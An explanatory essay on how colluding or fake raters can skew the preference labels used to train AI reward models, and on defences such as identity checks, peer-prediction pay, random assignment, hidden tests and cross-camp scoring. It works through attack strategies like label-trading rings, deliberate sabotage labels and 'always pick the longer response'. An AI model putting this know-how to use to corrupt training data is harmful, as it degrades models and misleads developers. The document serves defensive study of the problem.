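Sybil accounts add copies of a voter. Some voting rules can also go wrong when someone adds copies of an option. In the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two when they are the only options. Then someone adds green, which everyone ranks just below red, as if it were a slightly worse copy. In the Borda count, this gives red an extra point from all five voters and blue an extra point from only the three who prefer it, so red wins by seven to six.

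Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model has a similar weakness. Adding a near-copy of an existing response can noticeably change the scores, even if the labels accurately reflect what people think. This can happen by accident, because language models often write similar responses to the same prompt. The remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In an experiment with language models as raters, adding near-copies changed the scores significantly more under the standard method than under the weighted one.

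The weighted fit doesn't help with duplicate raters. It compares responses with one another and receives no information about who supplied each label, so 25 accounts that give the same labels look like 25 people who agree. A developer who kept track of the accounts could give less weight to raters with similar labels. This correlation discount would penalise honest agreement among raters, as it does among donors.

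## Checking, paying and assigning raters

Identity checks can help a developer tell whether 25 accounts that agree belong to 25 people or to one. Developers can also change how they pay raters and which comparisons each rater sees, which hinders some deals between raters even when each account belongs to a different person.

### Identity checks

Gitcoin's identity system, Passport, moved to the Holonym Foundation in December 2024 and is now called Human Passport. Users collect "stamps", each recording one check, and their score is the sum of the stamps' weights. The default pass mark is 20, but organisers can set their own. Human Passport's *Passport Stamp Weights* lists January 2026 weights of 22.5 for activity on the Ethereum blockchain, 16 for a government ID, 6 for a biometric check and 1.5 for a phone number. An experienced Ethereum user can therefore reach 20 without showing any document,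 while someone with only a government ID needs another stamp.

A high score is evidence of a unique person, but anyone willing to pay can build up a second identity. *The Price of Forgery* proposes rating identity schemes by how many dollars it takes to forge an identity they accept. In quadratic funding, an owner who splits a donation of c among fake accounts gains another c/k for each one she adds, so forgery loses money if each account costs more than c/k. With k at 20, that threshold is $5 for a donation of $100 and $50 for a donation of $1,000.

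No single price deters everyone, and *The limits of Sybil defense (and how composability might help)*, a post on Gitcoin's forum, warns that expensive checks can exclude honest people who can't afford them.

Colluders who each use their own real identity don't pay this price, because they don't need any others. human.tech, which makes Passport, concedes in *Human Passport x Gitcoin Grants* that attackers can also collude across real identities.

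### Who is behind a rater's account

Companies that hire raters check identities too, but owners can sell or share verified accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, an AI-training company owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays more in Europe and the United States than in poorer countries, so people elsewhere buy European or American accounts, or work through them and split the wages with the owners. One seller asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, then demanded more money and never handed over the account. A man in Kenya said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

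Someone who controls 40 verified accounts could easily tell the people using them which responses to prefer. But the people AlgorithmWatch interviewed wanted wages, not influence over a model. A similar trade exists in online surveys. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found social networks where people share ways to get into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker IDs for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

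An account may also have no person behind it. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms for AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used different tests on seven platforms and found many more failures.

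Other researchers looked for people who get help from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying and pasting during a short survey in mid-2025 and asked participants whether they had used AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with those users' 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research.

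| Study | What the figures count | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as AI agents | 1% or less, as on all platforms except MTurk | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed tests for AI agents | 6% | 40% |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants suspected of using AI for written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |

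The first two rows differ partly because no test is perfect. Of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed, so the share of agents on Prolific was probably nearer 4 per cent than 6. Gordon's team reported no errors in its pilot tests, but Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded the study and employs two of the team. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. Gordon's team thought the responses it flagged on MTurk looked more like the work of older scripts than of AI agents.

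Sehgal and colleagues found that workers risked little by using AI. Prolific's clients approved 99.6 per cent of the submissions made with AI help, including all 60 in which the researchers could see instructions forbidding it. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers. Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover answers of this kind, which include preference labels.

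These figures come from research platforms and may not hold for the contractors who train AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects. Two said that companies had fired workers for using AI, and one had apparently lost a job for it.

People who use the same chatbot can give similar answers and so appear to be colluding when they have no agreement. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, six named Alan Turing and five named Leonardo da Vinci. On MTurk, 41 per cent of participants had closely related internet addresses, which Xu and Malkin say may indicate coordination.

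### Paying raters who agree

A developer who can't check a rater's answer may be tempted to pay her for matching other raters. Some blockchain projects settle questions similarly. Participants stake tokens on one of two answers, and those who picked the less popular one lose their stakes to the others. Ito (2024), in *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics*, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people vote for what they expect others to choose, regardless of their own opinions. Ito adds that this problem seems less serious in experiments than in theory.

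Raters who are paid for matching each other can earn more by always giving the same answer than by judging each comparison. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, and two raters each find it 80 per cent of the time, independently. Both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so they match on 68 per cent of comparisons. Two raters who always answer "A" match on all of them.

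Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a rater against other raters when nobody knows the correct answer. To correct for empty agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a version in 2013 that pays a rater for how often she matches a partner on the same comparison, minus how often their answers match on unrelated comparisons. Suppose A and B are each the correct answer half the time, and two honest raters match on 68% of shared comparisons. They match on 50% of unrelated ones, so each scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always answer "A" match on every comparison, shared or unrelated, so they score zero.

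| What both raters do | Match on the same comparison | Match on unrelated comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly, right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The rule also rewards care. A rater who hurries and is right only 70 per cent of the time scores 0.12 with an honest partner. But the incentive shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If A is correct nine times out of ten, two honest raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time score only 0.06. In preference labelling, a developer can avoid this by randomising which response appears as A.

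The last row of the table shows the main weakness. Two raters who agree to choose the longer response give answers that vary from one comparison to the next and always match, so they earn almost three times as much as honest raters. They need to agree on the rule only once. Two raters who submit the same chatbot's choices would score just as well without agreeing on anything.

Paying raters for matches can even encourage members of a ring to keep their promises. In the earlier example of 100 raters, a member of the A bloc had no financial reason to keep her promise on topic B. Suppose the developer pays her for matching another rater chosen at random. If everyone else honours the deal, she matches 58 per cent of the others by keeping her promise and 42 per cent by breaking it. Subtracting agreement on unrelated comparisons doesn't change this, because either choice matches half of them when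 the order is random. If each bloc had only five members, their answer would lose and the same payment would encourage her to break the deal.

A rater should also have no influence over the answer that determines her pay. Suppose a developer pays each of three raters for siding with the majority of the three. If the other two are each right 80 per cent of the time, they disagree on 32 per cent of comparisons, and the third rater is then paid whatever she picks. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes judging each paid adviser against a label produced without that adviser's own report. This would remove the problem in the example, but Della Penna lists collusion and identity among the problems that remain.

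### Random assignment and hidden tests

Small rings have difficulty coordinating when the developer assigns comparisons to raters at random. Suppose a ring has 10 of a developer's 1,000 raters, and three raters label each comparison. About one comparison in 3,700 will go to at least two members of the ring. If members could choose their own comparisons, they could form a majority on any comparison they liked.

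Random assignment also makes peer prediction safer. A member of this ring has less than a 1 per cent chance of being paired with another member on any comparison. If she always chooses the longer response and is paired with an honest rater, she scores close to zero unless longer responses tend to be better.

Safeguards work less well against large blocs. If a bloc makes up a fifth of all raters, its members form a majority on about one comparison in ten. They still supply a fifth of the labels on every topic, which was enough for the trade among 100 raters to succeed.

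Hidden test items, whose answers the developer already knows, catch people who consistently label badly. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. Someone who always labeled this way would fail at least half of the tests.

A rater who lies only as a favour to her partners is much harder to catch. Suppose she labels 500 comparisons, of which 25 are tests, and her partners' topic makes up 1 per cent of the work. The chance that any of the tests cover that topic is only 22 per cent. Even if one does, a single wrong answer won't stand out, because an honest rater who is right 80 per cent of the time gets about five of the 25 wrong. And if the topic is a matter of opinion, the developer has no correct answer to test her against.

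Asking raters about suspicious labels may not show whether they were honest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. An honest rater may therefore be unable to explain a label, or may defend one she never gave. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy on standard tests.

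Capping how much each person can label works best when a few people cause most of the problems. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 5 per cent of workers produced 64 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding those workers cut the overall rate of such submissions from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A cap on each account does little against a ring, since every member has a separate allowance.

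### Comparing models of known strength

Hidden tests don't suit ordinary users, who write their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes measuring how carefully these users label by having them compare responses from two models, one known to be stronger than the other. A careful user should prefer the stronger model's response more often than a careless user does.

In their formula, a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

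½ + η(p − ½)

where p is the share of attentive people who would prefer it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who always pays attention. If p is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and one who guesses picks it about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each user's record to judge whether to keep that person's labels.

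Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to supply the attentive choices. Discarding the least attentive fifth of users improved the trained model in all four main tests. Its win rate against the original model rose by one to six percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike and filtering didn't help.

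The method detects carelessness, so it can miss a dishonest rater who is attentive most of the time. If a ring member follows her partners' instructions on 2 per cent of comparisons and labels the rest attentively, she picks the stronger model about 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for an honest user. No filter could tell the two apart from 50 labels. Someone who always picks the worse response would stand out, but the algorithm would treat that person as careless.

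People with unusual tastes may also look careless. Cai and Li assume in most of their analysis that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. A user who likes short answers and often gets them from the weaker model would score low even if she read carefully.

Removing raters can change the overall verdict as well as reduce noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's judgement about harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They argue that many such labels never expressed a real preference. A developer who agrees still has to check whose opinions are removed along with the noise.

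### Discounting raters who agree

Gitcoin discounts correlated donations because its funding formula pays projects more for having more separate backers. Donors have no correct answer to converge on, so heavy overlap in their choices suggests a common cause such as friendship, shared work or a deal. Raters answering a factual question, however, can agree because they are both right. Two independent raters who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on 90.5 per cent of comparisons with two options, while two who are right 60 per cent of the time agree on only 52 per cent. If the developer weighted each pair by how often they disagreed, the less accurate pair would count about five times as much.

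For factual questions, shared mistakes are a better warning sign. Two independent raters who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time should both be wrong on 4 per cent of test items. If they are both wrong on 15 per cent, their mistakes are connected. They may have made a deal, but they may also be using the same chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can also push raters' labels in the same direction, even when they work independently. In all these cases, it is reasonable to discount labels for shared mistakes, because the second rater's label adds little new information to the first's.

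Developers may lack the data to apply such a discount. Gitcoin's donors chose from the same few hundred projects, so their choices often overlapped. But if 1,000 raters each label 500 comparisons and three raters see each one, any two raters share only about one comparison on average. Random assignment makes collusion harder but also leaves less evidence of it. A developer could give all raters a common set of comparisons, but if a ring coordinated on one comparison in 50, its members' agreement with each other would rise only from 68 to 68.6 per cent.

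The case for discounting agreement itself is stronger when people disagree about values, but it still depends on why the developer is collecting labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that serve as evidence from those that carry authority, as a vote does. If labels are votes and the developer wants to represent its users, 60 people with the same opinion should count as 60. If the developer instead wants to find responses that people who usually disagree can all accept, a discount is appropriate. Developers can separate questions about values from objective ones to some extent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, divided its reference labels into objective and potentially controversial ones.

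### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the scoring model, which treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, how generous the rater is, how good the note is, how well the note's slant fits the rater's own leanings, and noise. The system estimates all of these from the ratings and shows a note only if its quality score is high enough.

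Suppose 80 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning raters judge two notes. All of the right-leaning raters and two of the left-leaning ones find the first note helpful, which is 82 per cent of everyone. In each camp, 70 per cent find the second note helpful. A simple vote would favour the first note. In a simplified version of the model with one position for each camp, a note's quality depends on the average of the two camps' approval rates. The average is 55 per cent for the first note and 70 per cent for the second, so the second wins.

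A developer could score AI responses the same way, and a bloc drawn from one camp would then have much less influence. But the method doesn't suit factual questions, even polarising ones. If the first note is a true correction that left-leaning readers dislike, it scores lower than a note that offends nobody.

Requiring agreement across camps also creates an opportunity for reciprocal backing. Suppose ten more left-leaning raters support the first note as a favour. The left's approval rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the average rises from 55 to 80, and the first note now wins. The model would not discount their support, because these raters normally disagree with the note's other backers. If ten right-leaning raters return the favour on a note that the left likes, that note's average rises by only about 6 points, because they are a much smaller share of their camp. Each vote from the smaller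 camp counts four times as much in this example, so its members would be the most valuable partners in a trade.
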